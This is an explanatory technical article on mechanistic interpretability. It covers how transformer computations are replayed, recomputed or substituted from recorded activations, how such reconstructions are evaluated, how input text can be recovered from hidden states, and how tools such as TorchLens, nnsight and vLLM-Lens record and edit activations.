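# Reconstructing a model's computation from recorded activations

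## What does it mean to rebuild a model's computation from recorded activations?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. The values it computes along the way are its activations. Mechanistic interpretability studies activations, together with the network's weights (the parameters set by training), to find out how a network arrives at its output. Researchers in this field often save activations from one run and use them later to repeat the rest of the computation, calculate values they did not save, or check whether a simpler model computes the same thing. All three uses are called reconstruction.

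*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. It divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Reconstruction is mostly a way to do the testing, because someone who claims to know how a network produced an answer should be able to produce that answer again from the parts. How much a successful reconstruction proves depends on which parts the researcher rebuilt and what they rebuilt them from.

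### One forward pass through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of a forward pass in order.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. For each token the model takes the matching row of a large table, the embedding matrix, so that five tokens become five vectors of, say, 4,096 numbers each. (Information about word order enters here in some models and inside attention in others.)

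These vectors are the first state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at every token position and to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the residual stream on entry, one layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(norm(h′))

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

"Norm" stands for normalisation. The classic version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the scale and shift. Many models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

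Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At a given position, a head multiplies the normalised vector by a weight matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. At the word "is", a head might put most of its weight on "France".

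The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The neurons' activations are the entries of the longer vector just after the nonlinear function is applied.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

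Until that pick, the tokens and the weights fully determine every activation. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream's state at any layer as the embedding plus the sum of all block outputs so far. They leave normalisation out of the formula, arguing that the divisor is constant for a fixed input. This works for adding up the contributions in a recording, but it works less well once somebody edits an activation, because the edited vector generally has a different standard deviation, which changes the divisor.

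### What a hook saves

The software normally discards most of these numbers as it goes. To keep some, a researcher attaches a hook, a function that runs when the forward pass reaches a chosen point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a typical design in Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own research. Garçon assigns names to points inside the model, such as the neuron activations of the MLP in layer 4. The hook receives the array of numbers at its point and can save it. It can also return a changed array, which replaces the original for the rest of the pass. Setting a neuron to zero in this way is an ablation. The recording is the set of saved arrays, which the researcher collects after the run, each filed under the name of its point.

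Researchers could in principle save every activation, but this is rarely sensible because there are so many. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 4,096 numbers per position, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 512 million attention weights and 131 million residual-stream numbers, counting only the state after each layer. Garçon therefore saves only what the researcher requests, and a hook can reduce the data before it is saved, for example by keeping a single token position or the ten highest activations over millions of examples. Most recordings are similarly selective, although TorchLens, a package for PyTorch models, can log every operation in a pass.

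The weights are a separate matter. Garçon has its own command for fetching them, and a recording of activations does not contain them.

### Continuing, recomputing and substituting

Suppose the researcher has saved the residual stream after layer 10 at every token position. She can load it and run layers 11 to 32 with the original weights. This continues the run from a saved state and should produce the same logits as the original run. It doesn't test layers 1 to 10, because the saved vectors already include their output.

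She may instead want a value that no hook saved, such as the attention weights of one head in layer 11. She can recompute them from the saved residual stream entering that layer by normalising it, multiplying by the head's query and key matrices, and applying the softmax. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger recomputes some of its values this way.

Substituting means training a second, more readable model and putting its output where a saved value used to be. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild an activation from a few active features out of many. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, which is why *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) treats it as a functional substitute for the MLP rather than just a description of a vector. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes the usual procedure for autoencoders, which is to replace the activations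 at one layer with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model forward. *Circuit Tracing* goes further by replacing the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder", whose features can contribute to several later layers. The result is a replacement model, which is the original with some parts exchanged for interpretable approximations.

People conflate these operations, which causes confusion about what a good match shows. Continuing and recomputing use the model's own weights, so any wrong numbers are due to a bug, a missing value or rounding. If the numbers are right, the researcher has learned that her record is sound, but not yet what the numbers mean. A substitute has its own weights, so some error is normal, and a close match is at least some evidence for the explanation the substitute is based on.

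### Three standards of success

The mildest standard is that the rebuilt internal values match the recorded ones. For substitutes the common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) defines it as the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the original data:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

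where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. Let four one-number activations be 0, 2, 4 and 6, with mean 3. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the reconstructions are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2, and the FVU is 2/20 = 0.1. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. A reconstruction that always returns the mean scores 1, and a worse one can score above 1.

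A reconstruction can have a low FVU and still produce a bad output. Suppose the activations are (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1), and the reconstruction gets the first number exactly right but always gives 0.5 for the second. The FVU is 1/101, or about 1%, but the reconstruction has lost all the information in the second number. If the later layers depend only on that number, the output will be the same for all four activations.

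So the next standard is that the output on this input stays the same. Here the common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions over next tokens:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the original run might give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, while the run with the substitute gives each 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. Swapping the distributions gives 0.223, so the order matters. *SharedSAE* puts the original run first and averages the divergence over token positions.

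The most demanding standard is that the rebuilt computation responds as the original does when something changes. Two short programs show that the other standards can hold while this one fails:

Original: A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

Substitute: A = X, B = X, Y = B.

The input X is 0 or 1. For either input, both programs compute the same internal values A and B and the same output Y, so the FVU for the internal values is zero. If we force one internal value, the programs behave differently.

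| Run | Y in the original | Y in the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, nothing forced | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, nothing forced | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 1, B forced to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The programs adapt a worked example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), where each candidate explanation keeps some of the internal nodes and sets the others to zero. Keeping A alone, B alone or both gives the right output on every input. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle which one to choose, since A alone and B alone are equally small. When the test also includes forced values, only the explanation that keeps both nodes passes.

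Something similar happens in trained networks, though so far only in small ones. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that only computes the absolute value of each entry of its input. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature specifically for that input, though the original layer has no such feature. Olah calls the note very preliminary. He is also somewhat optimistic, because transcoders replace the model one step at a time, and two sorting programs whose memory has to agree after every step are probably the same program. Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge from the original computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism, they can rewrite a computation of several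 steps as a sum of one-step computations and still match the model's behaviour.

Some recent work includes the harder standard in its definition of success. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce the decisions of models trained on tables of data. A rule must agree with the model's outputs on three separate measures, and still agree after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the field too often treats two mechanisms as equally faithful because their outputs agree in tests.

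*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open model can stand in for a closed one, ranks the standards differently. It puts similar predictions lowest, similar reactions to deleted pieces of input next, and similar internal mechanisms at the top. That order makes sense when one model's internals are inaccessible. But a researcher with a recording already has the internal values and can easily copy them. Matching how the model responds to changes is harder, and no test of it is complete, because nobody can try every change. In the two-line example it is obvious which values to force, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right changes in a large network with redundant pathways as an open problem.

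### A recording without weights, and a transcript without activations

If we save X, A, B and Y from either program for every possible input, we get the same two rows, one of zeros and one of ones. No analysis of those rows can show whether Y depends on A, because A and B are equal in both. That information is in the line of code that computes Y. In a transformer, the weights and architecture correspond to that line, and without them nobody can work out from a recording what would have happened if one value had been different.

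Larger tables do contain correlations, and researchers look for them with probes, small classifiers that predict some property of the input from the activations. Barez and colleagues caution that probing existing activations does not generally provide causal evidence about what a concept does in the computation. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using activations from BERT, an older language model, and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real model did far better than guessing at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on the random copies.

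Replaying activations also differs from feeding a saved transcript back to the model. A transcript holds only text, so feeding it back is a rerun, in which the model computes every activation again, starting from the embeddings. If the weights and tokens are exactly the same, including any system prompt that the user never saw, the activations will match the originals apart from rounding. If the model instead generates its answer again, the software may pick a different token, and the rest of the run will then be on different text.

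A researcher who can edit only the transcript has to change words, and changing one word can alter every activation at that position and all later ones. With saved activations and the weights, she can, for example, start the computation at layer 10 and change a single neuron there, leaving the text and all earlier layers unchanged.

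## Which recorded activations are enough to recompute the rest?

Whether a recording is enough depends on which values the model computes from which. Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, so that h(0, t) is the embedding of token t. With the positions written out, the update for layer ℓ is

m(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Attn(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t))

h(ℓ, t) = m(ℓ, t) + MLP(m(ℓ, t))

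Here m is the state between the two blocks, and Attn and MLP include the normalisation that comes before them. Only Attn uses more than one position, and it never uses positions after t.

Suppose a researcher wants a value that no hook saved. She can look up which values go directly into it. If the recording contains all of them, she computes the value. If one is missing, she looks up what goes into that one, and so on backwards through the network. Either every branch of this search ends at a saved value, and she can compute forwards from there, or some branch gets all the way back to the input without meeting one. So, given the weights, a recording is enough to compute a later value if every path from the input to that value passes through something in the recording. (The input includes the position numbers, which many models use in attention at every layer, but the researcher knows those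 anyway if she has the whole sequence.)

Saving the residual stream after layer 10 at every position is enough to recompute layers 11 to 32, because those layers use nothing else from the lower part of the network.

The neuron activations in layer 10's MLP are not enough, even if she saves all of them at every position. The second formula adds m(10, t) to the MLP's output, so information can reach layer 11 without going through the MLP. The outputs of all the blocks in layers 1 to 10 are not enough either, because the embedding bypasses every block. If she also saves the embeddings, the recording is enough, because all of these vectors add up to h(10, t).

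### One position and the key-value cache

Saving a single position is usually not enough. Suppose the recording for the prompt "The capital of France is" holds only the state at "is" after layer 10. Layer 11 also needs a key and a value from every earlier token. It computes those for "France" from h(10, 4), which is missing, so there is an open path from the token "France" to the output.

The researcher can block that path by also saving the keys and values of the first four positions in layers 11 to 32. Saving them for layer 11 alone isn't enough, because layer 12 computes its key for "France" from h(11, 4), which she can't compute either. She doesn't need the keys and values of layers 1 to 10, because the saved vector already includes what attention in those layers added at "is". There is no attention after layer 32, so the vector at "is" after that layer is enough to compute the next-token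 probabilities.

Software that runs language models already stores these numbers in the key-value cache. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the two phases of running a model on a server. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates one token at a time, and the query at the new position attends over the whole cache.

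The cache works because earlier positions never depend on later ones, so old keys and values stay correct as the text grows. Editing an earlier position makes some of them incorrect. If the researcher changes the state at "France" after layer 10, the saved keys and values are no longer correct at "France" in layers 11 to 32 or at "is" in layers 12 to 32.

The cache also takes more storage than the residual stream. If every head has its own keys and values and the model's width is 4,096, the cache has 2 × 4,096 numbers per layer for each earlier position, or 180,224 for the 22 layers above layer 10. The residual stream after layer 10 has 4,096 numbers per position. The difference is smaller in the many models that share keys and values between heads. With the cache, the researcher only has to compute one position instead of all of them.

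### Architectures with extra connections

The rule about paths holds for any network, but one layer of residual stream is only enough if the layers have no other connections. If they do, the researcher also has to save whatever travels along the extra connections. In encoder-decoder transformers such as T5, every decoder layer also attends to the encoder's output, so a recording from the middle of the decoder needs that output as well. U-Nets, common in image generation, send activations from early layers directly to late ones. Some language models save memory by having an upper layer reuse the keys and values of a lower one. If layer 20 reuses those of layer 5, the residual stream after layer 10 doesn't block the path between them.

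Recurrent models such as Mamba need extra data only when the recording covers a single position. A recurrent layer keeps one fixed-size array, the recurrent state, and updates it at each token, rather than keeping a key and a value for every past token. If the recording contains the residual stream at every position, the layer can rebuild its state by processing the saved vectors from the start. If it contains only one position, the researcher also needs the recurrent state of every layer above. Some models use both recurrence and attention, so they need the recurrent state as well as the keys and values. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the attention cache of one context with the recurrent state of another. The recurrent state governed the language and persona, so a recording of keys and values alone would have missed them.

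### How Transformer Debugger recomputes activations

OpenAI's Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger in March 2024 to help researchers find which parts of a small language model produce a particular behaviour. The announcement, *Transformer Debugger*, gives the example of asking why the model outputs token A instead of token B for a prompt. The original code is in OpenAI's *transformer-debugger* repository on GitHub, which was last updated in June 2024, according to a 2025 listing.

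Part of this code uses a saved residual stream to compute other activations, which OpenAI calls "reconstituted" activations. The code computes each one from the residual stream state immediately before it.

| Value wanted | Starting point | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | Residual stream before the attention block | Normalise, compute queries and keys, take their dot products |
| Attention weights | Same | Same, then apply the softmax |
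| MLP neuron activations | Residual stream between attention and MLP | Normalise, multiply by the first matrix, apply the nonlinear function |
| Autoencoder features | Residual stream before the block that the autoencoder was trained on | Recompute the block's neurons or output, then apply the encoder |
| Log-probabilities of tokens | Residual stream after the last layer | Normalise, multiply by the unembedding matrix, apply the softmax and take logarithms |

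The code uses the model's own layers for these steps. For instance, to get the attention scores, it runs the normalised vectors through the original attention block and copies the scores with a hook. The tool doesn't need the block's later outputs, so a second hook then replaces the scores with an empty array, and the remaining operations take almost no compute. The attention functions need the residual stream at every position, as the path rule requires, while the MLP functions could work on one position at a time.

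Recomputing saves space. It also gives Transformer Debugger a function from the residual stream to, say, one neuron's activation, and the tool can differentiate that function. The gradient is how fast the activation changes with each entry of the residual stream. The tool multiplies the gradient entry by entry with the vector that an earlier component added to the stream, then sums the products to get what it calls the component's direct effect. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and an attention head added (3, 1), the head's direct effect on the neuron is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. One gradient is enough to compare all the earlier components that might have affected a neuron. To compare one earlier component's effects on many later ones, the tool uses a related method that carries a vector forward through the derivatives.

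Normalisation complicates gradients because changing one entry of the residual stream also changes the divisor applied to every entry. For example, RMSNorm without a learned scale divides a residual stream of (3, 4) by the square root of (9 + 16)/2, or about 3.54, so the first entry becomes 0.85. If the divisor stayed the same, the first normalised entry would rise by 1/3.54 = 0.28 per unit increase in the first number. But the divisor also grows, so the true derivative is only 0.18. Transformer Debugger has a setting that holds the divisor constant when it takes gradients, which changes the gradients but not the recomputed activations. Normalisation then becomes a linear operation, so the contributions of different components add up, but they leave out any effect a component has by changing the divisor. Attribution graphs use the same simplification.

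### What a recording costs

A model's activations can be recomputed from its weights and the input tokens. Storing the token IDs takes about 4 bytes each, or 4 kB for 1,000 tokens. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, saving the residual stream once per layer takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 262 MB for 1,000 tokens. That is about 65,000 times the size of the token IDs.

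Saving one layer instead of 32 brings this down to 8,192 bytes per token, and the researcher can still compute everything above that layer. Saving the attention weights too would have little benefit and would take about another gigabyte for 1,000 tokens.

For an occasional question about a short prompt, rerunning the model is almost always better than saving its activations. A model of this size can process 1,000 tokens in well under a second on a modern GPU. Saving activations makes sense when someone needs the same ones many times, when the model takes a great deal of compute to run, or when the exact numbers matter, since a rerun on other hardware may round differently.

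Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model is a good case for saving activations. Goodfire wanted to train one on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, and needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken 347 days. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. With ten such machines, the job takes six hours.

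Because the text already existed, Goodfire could skip decode and run everything through the faster prefill phase. It made two additions to the server. The first copies activations to a spare area of GPU memory, from which a separate process moves them to ordinary memory and then to disk, so that saving them doesn't delay the forward pass. The second tracks which token each vector came from. SGLang complicates this by joining tokens from unrelated requests into one long array and cutting long prompts into chunks. The eight GPUs also share the work within each layer, so a hook at some points in the layer would have captured only part of a vector. Goodfire therefore saved the residual stream just after the MLP adds its output, when the GPUs have already combined their results.

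After compression, the 3 billion vectors take up about 33 TB, or 11 kB per token, while the text stored as token numbers would take 12 GB. One machine produces roughly 150 MB of compressed activations per second, and a good solid-state disk can read several gigabytes per second. Reading saved activations is therefore at least ten times faster than running the model again, and it doesn't occupy eight GPUs. But sixty layers at this rate would need almost 2 petabytes, so it makes sense to choose the layer carefully beforehand.

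Goodfire stores the vectors by sequence, with their token positions, so the recording is also enough to continue the run above the saved layer. Training an autoencoder requires much less, because it treats each vector separately and would work just as well on shuffled vectors.

### Recovering the input from activations

The path rule does not help with the layers below the saved one. To recompute those, the researcher needs the tokens. If she has only the activations, she would first have to recover the tokens from them, if that is possible.

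Normalisation is a reason to doubt this. It can turn different vectors into practically the same one, as in the earlier example of (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), and the original vector can't be recovered from the result alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) responds that typical language models are not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, but may still be invertible on the token sequences they actually receive. There are only finitely many token sequences up to any given length, so a model can lose information about vectors in general and still give a different result for each sequence.

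*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers are almost always injective, meaning that different prompts, up to the maximum length, give different final vectors at the last token position. The proof assumes that the model's functions are real-analytic, which means that around every point a power series describes them exactly. This is true of the activation function GELU but not of ReLU. The proof also assumes that the starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

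The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is also real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn from a Gaussian has probability zero of being either. To rule out the first possibility, the proof constructs weights that give the two prompts different final vectors, for example by making one head attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same final vector still has measure zero. The last step is to show that gradient descent has probability zero of moving the weights into this set.

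The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models, meaning different prompts with the same vector. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two vectors within 0.000001 of each other, the threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. With Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs and no collisions.

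I would not expect random search to find much here in any case: GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens.

 Such a search can support the theorem but cannot replace the proof.

The proof assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, which computers don't have. A final vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. There are therefore more token sequences of length 3,900 than possible final vectors, so some sequences must produce the same vector. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so two real documents may well never share a final vector, but the guarantee for all prompts can't hold on real hardware if the model accepts long prompts.

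Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested the effect of rounding activations in Llama 3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues also report tests at 4 bits without collisions, but they rounded the weights rather than the resulting vectors. Von Strauss adds that the proof that training preserves injectivity doesn't cover common training practices such as clipping gradients or updating weights at low precision.

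Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm called SipIt for finding the unique prompt that produced a set of activations. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one reproduces the saved vector. It keeps that token and does the same at the second position, and so on. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million trials, and SipIt uses gradients to try the likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future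 work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SipIt code on 100 prompts of 10 tokens each and also recovered every prompt exactly. Their own version searches over continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end of each search. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and a longer list of candidate tokens. Its mistakes are easy to spot by running the recovered tokens through the model. Correct prompts reproduced the saved vectors almost perfectly, while a wrong token caused a visible error at its own position and at later ones. A researcher could use the same check to test whether the tokens stored with a recording are the ones that produced it.

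Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity provides a sound basis for probing, because missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. This is right, but the theorem holds for random weights too, so it isn't evidence about what a model has learned. It also doesn't show that later layers use a difference between two vectors, which may be as small as 0.001.

Anyone who shares the activations at every position of a layer, for a model whose weights are public, is more or less sharing the text. Sharing the key-value cache is no safer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* cites earlier work that recovered the prompt from the cache of a single layer. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tried to protect saved activations by adding random noise. With one type of noise, the share of GPT-2 prompts that an attacker could recover fell from 94% to zero.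 But noise also changes what the model computes from the saved vector, and none of the 1,536 noise settings he tested kept the activations moderately useful while providing moderate privacy against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

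## How does a tool replay a recorded pass and check its record?

To recompute part of a pass, a tool needs the saved values, the operations that produced them, and a list of which values went into which operation. For example, suppose a small network takes two numbers and has two hidden units. The first unit adds the inputs, and the second subtracts the second input from the first. A ReLU then turns negative values into zero, and the output is twice the first hidden unit plus five times the second. For the input (1, 2), the hidden values are (3, −1) before the ReLU and (3, 0) after it, so the output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6.

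### How TorchLens records a pass

*Extracting and visualizing hidden activations and computational graphs of PyTorch models* (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) describes how TorchLens builds such a record. PyTorch, a library many researchers use to write their models, stores numbers in arrays called tensors. Before the forward pass starts, TorchLens wraps extra code around every PyTorch function that returns a tensor, leaving the model's own code unchanged. Whenever the model calls one of these functions, the wrapper logs the function, its inputs and its result.

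The wrapper also attaches an identifier, or "barcode", to each result. When a later function receives that result as an input, the wrapper looks up the barcode and logs the earlier operation as a parent of the new one. By the end of the pass, these links form a graph of the whole computation, and TorchLens removes the wrappers. For the small network, the record looks like this:

| Name | Operation | Parent | Saved result |
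|---|---|---|---|
| input_1_0 | none | none | (1, 2) |
| linear_1_1 | Multiply by the hidden weights | input_1_0 | (3, −1) |
| relu_1_2 | ReLU | linear_1_1 | (3, 0) |
| linear_2_3 | Multiply by the output weights | relu_1_2 | 6 |

The names follow TorchLens's convention, in which relu_1_2 is the first ReLU and the second operation after the input. Each entry also refers to the function that ran and any trained weights it used, so this record holds more than activations and can be enough to rerun the computation.

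Ordinary PyTorch hooks attach to modules, the named blocks into which programmers divide a model. They can capture a module's input and output, but not the steps in between. Programmers can write a ReLU either as a separate module or as a function call inside a larger one. The computation is the same, and TorchLens logs the ReLU in both cases, but an ordinary hook can attach to it only if it is a separate module.

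TorchLens can't log what happens inside a single PyTorch function. Many transformers compute attention with one fused function, which takes queries, keys and values and returns the weighted sum of the values. The attention weights never exist as a separate tensor, so TorchLens can't save them.

The record also contains only operations that ran. If the model's code has an if-statement, TorchLens logs only the branch that this input triggered.

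### Replaying an edit

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the output would have been if the second hidden unit had been 1 after the ReLU. A replay takes four steps:

1. Copy the record, so that the original is still there for comparison.
2. Replace (3, 0) with (3, 1) in the copy.
3. Follow the graph from parents to children to find every operation downstream of the edit.
4. Execute those operations in their original order, with inputs from the copy. Values that the edit can't affect stay as they were.

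Here only the last operation uses the edited values, and it gives 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. The hidden sums are still (3, −1) in the copy because they come before the edit.

Taylor and Kriegeskorte mentioned replay in 2023 as something that others could build on TorchLens. It is now part of the package: PyPI's *TorchLens* page, the package's entry in the public index of Python software, lists interventions as a feature since version 2.0. The user logs a pass with an option that prepares the record for edits, copies it with a command called "fork", attaches an edit to an operation, and calls "replay". There are ready-made edits for setting an activation to zero or to an average, scaling it, adding noise, and so on. (Further down, the same page still lists interventions among features for "the further future", so not all of it is up to date.)

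### When a replay and a rerun disagree

TorchLens also has a "rerun" command, which executes the model's own code again with the edit in place. PyPI recommends replay for edits that leave the graph unchanged, and rerun when the model should execute again. For the small network, both give 11. But three small changes to the program make them disagree:

| Program | Recorded output | Replay with the edit | Rerun with the edit |
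|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Doubles the output if the second hidden unit is above 0.5 | 6 | 11 | 22 |
| Adds random noise (0.3 on the first run, −0.1 on the second) | 6.3 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Adds the number of times the program has run so far | 7 | 12 | 13 |

In the doubling program, the second hidden unit was 0 in the original run, so the program skipped the doubling and the record doesn't contain it. The edit raises the unit to 1, which should trigger the doubling, but a replay can only execute recorded operations. The replay's answer of 11 is therefore a wrong prediction of what the program would do.

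The researcher can use the record to detect this. The comparison with 0.5 is an operation whose true-or-false result no other operation uses. TorchLens marks such results as probable if-statements, though Taylor and Kriegeskorte admit that this rule is not foolproof. If a replay changes such a result from false to true, the researcher needs a rerun.

Mixture-of-experts language models have branches like this. A router sends each token to a few of many expert MLPs, and an edit to the residual stream can change which experts are chosen. If the code runs only the chosen experts, the record has no operations for the others. Text generation also has a branch, because the loop stops when the model generates an end-of-text token.

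Values can also leave the graph even when the code has no branch. Suppose the code reads the second hidden unit from its tensor as an ordinary Python number and uses it to compute the output. In the design Taylor and Kriegeskorte describe, a Python number has no barcode, so the graph has no link from it to the hidden unit. The replay would treat the number as a constant and return 6 instead of 11.

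When a pass includes random noise, a replay is often better than a rerun. The noise doesn't depend on the hidden units, so the replay keeps the recorded 0.3, and the whole difference between 6.3 and 11.3 is due to the edit. A rerun draws new noise unless the researcher resets the random seed, which TorchLens lets her do. Even then, the noise may differ if the edit leads the program into a branch that draws an extra random number, because that changes every later draw.

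Dropout, which sets random entries of a tensor to zero during training, is harder to replay than added noise because it draws its random numbers inside the function. If dropout is downstream of the edit, the replay has to run it again, and it will drop different entries unless the tool has saved the state of the random number generator. Researchers usually avoid the problem by switching the model to evaluation mode, which turns dropout off.

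The counting program has hidden state, meaning data that a program keeps between runs. Its second run gives a higher output than its first even without an edit. Many real models keep a key-value cache between runs. If a researcher reruns a prompt without emptying the cache, the model attends to the old copy of the prompt as well as the new one.

None of this matters much for a single forward pass of a standard transformer in evaluation mode, because the sequence of operations doesn't depend on the activations. Replay and rerun therefore agree apart from rounding.

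### Tools that edit a model while it runs

TransformerLens, nnsight and vLLM-Lens read or change activations while the model runs, without a graph of saved operations. The researcher chooses in advance which activations to read or change. Each new edit requires another run, but the program then takes whatever branches the edited values lead to.

TransformerLens lets a researcher save or replace values at named points inside the model, including points in the middle of a block. The drawback, according to the documentation of a rival package, graphpatch, is that somebody has to rewrite the model's code to wrap each of these values. Graphpatch's developers tested against TransformerLens 2.4.1, so newer versions may not have this drawback.

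With nnsight, researchers can use the original model, typically from Hugging Face's Transformers library. They write ordinary-looking code that reads or changes the inputs and outputs of modules, and nnsight runs it when the pass reaches those modules. It can also send the experiment to a remote server, which helps researchers whose computers are too small for the model.

vLLM-Lens is a plugin for vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once. It works only on the residual stream. In return, it runs at nearly the speed of the server and supports models that are spread over many GPUs.

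Like the server that Goodfire modified, vLLM mixes tokens from several requests in one pass, so the plugin has to track which tokens belong to which request. Otherwise, an edit meant for one prompt could change the answer to another. When several GPUs share a layer, they all have to apply the edit, but only one needs to save the residual stream.

vLLM-Lens's developers had each tool generate 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and save one layer's residual stream at every token. On a single GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than plain Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's version for vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording.

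These numbers probably overstate vLLM-Lens's advantage somewhat, since its developers had tuned it on the same computing cluster. A development version of nnsight also matched its speed on one GPU, although it was still 1.9 times slower on four. vLLM-Lens clearly adds support for very large models. On four machines with four GPUs each, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes.

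| Tool | Can record | Can edit | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLens | Every PyTorch operation that ran | Any logged operation, by replay or rerun | Limited by memory if it saves everything |
| TransformerLens | Values at its named points | The same values, during a run | Slowest in the OPT-30B comparison |
| nnsight | Inputs and outputs of modules | The same values, during a run | Several GPUs, or a remote server |
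| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Residual stream, during a run | A trillion parameters on several machines |

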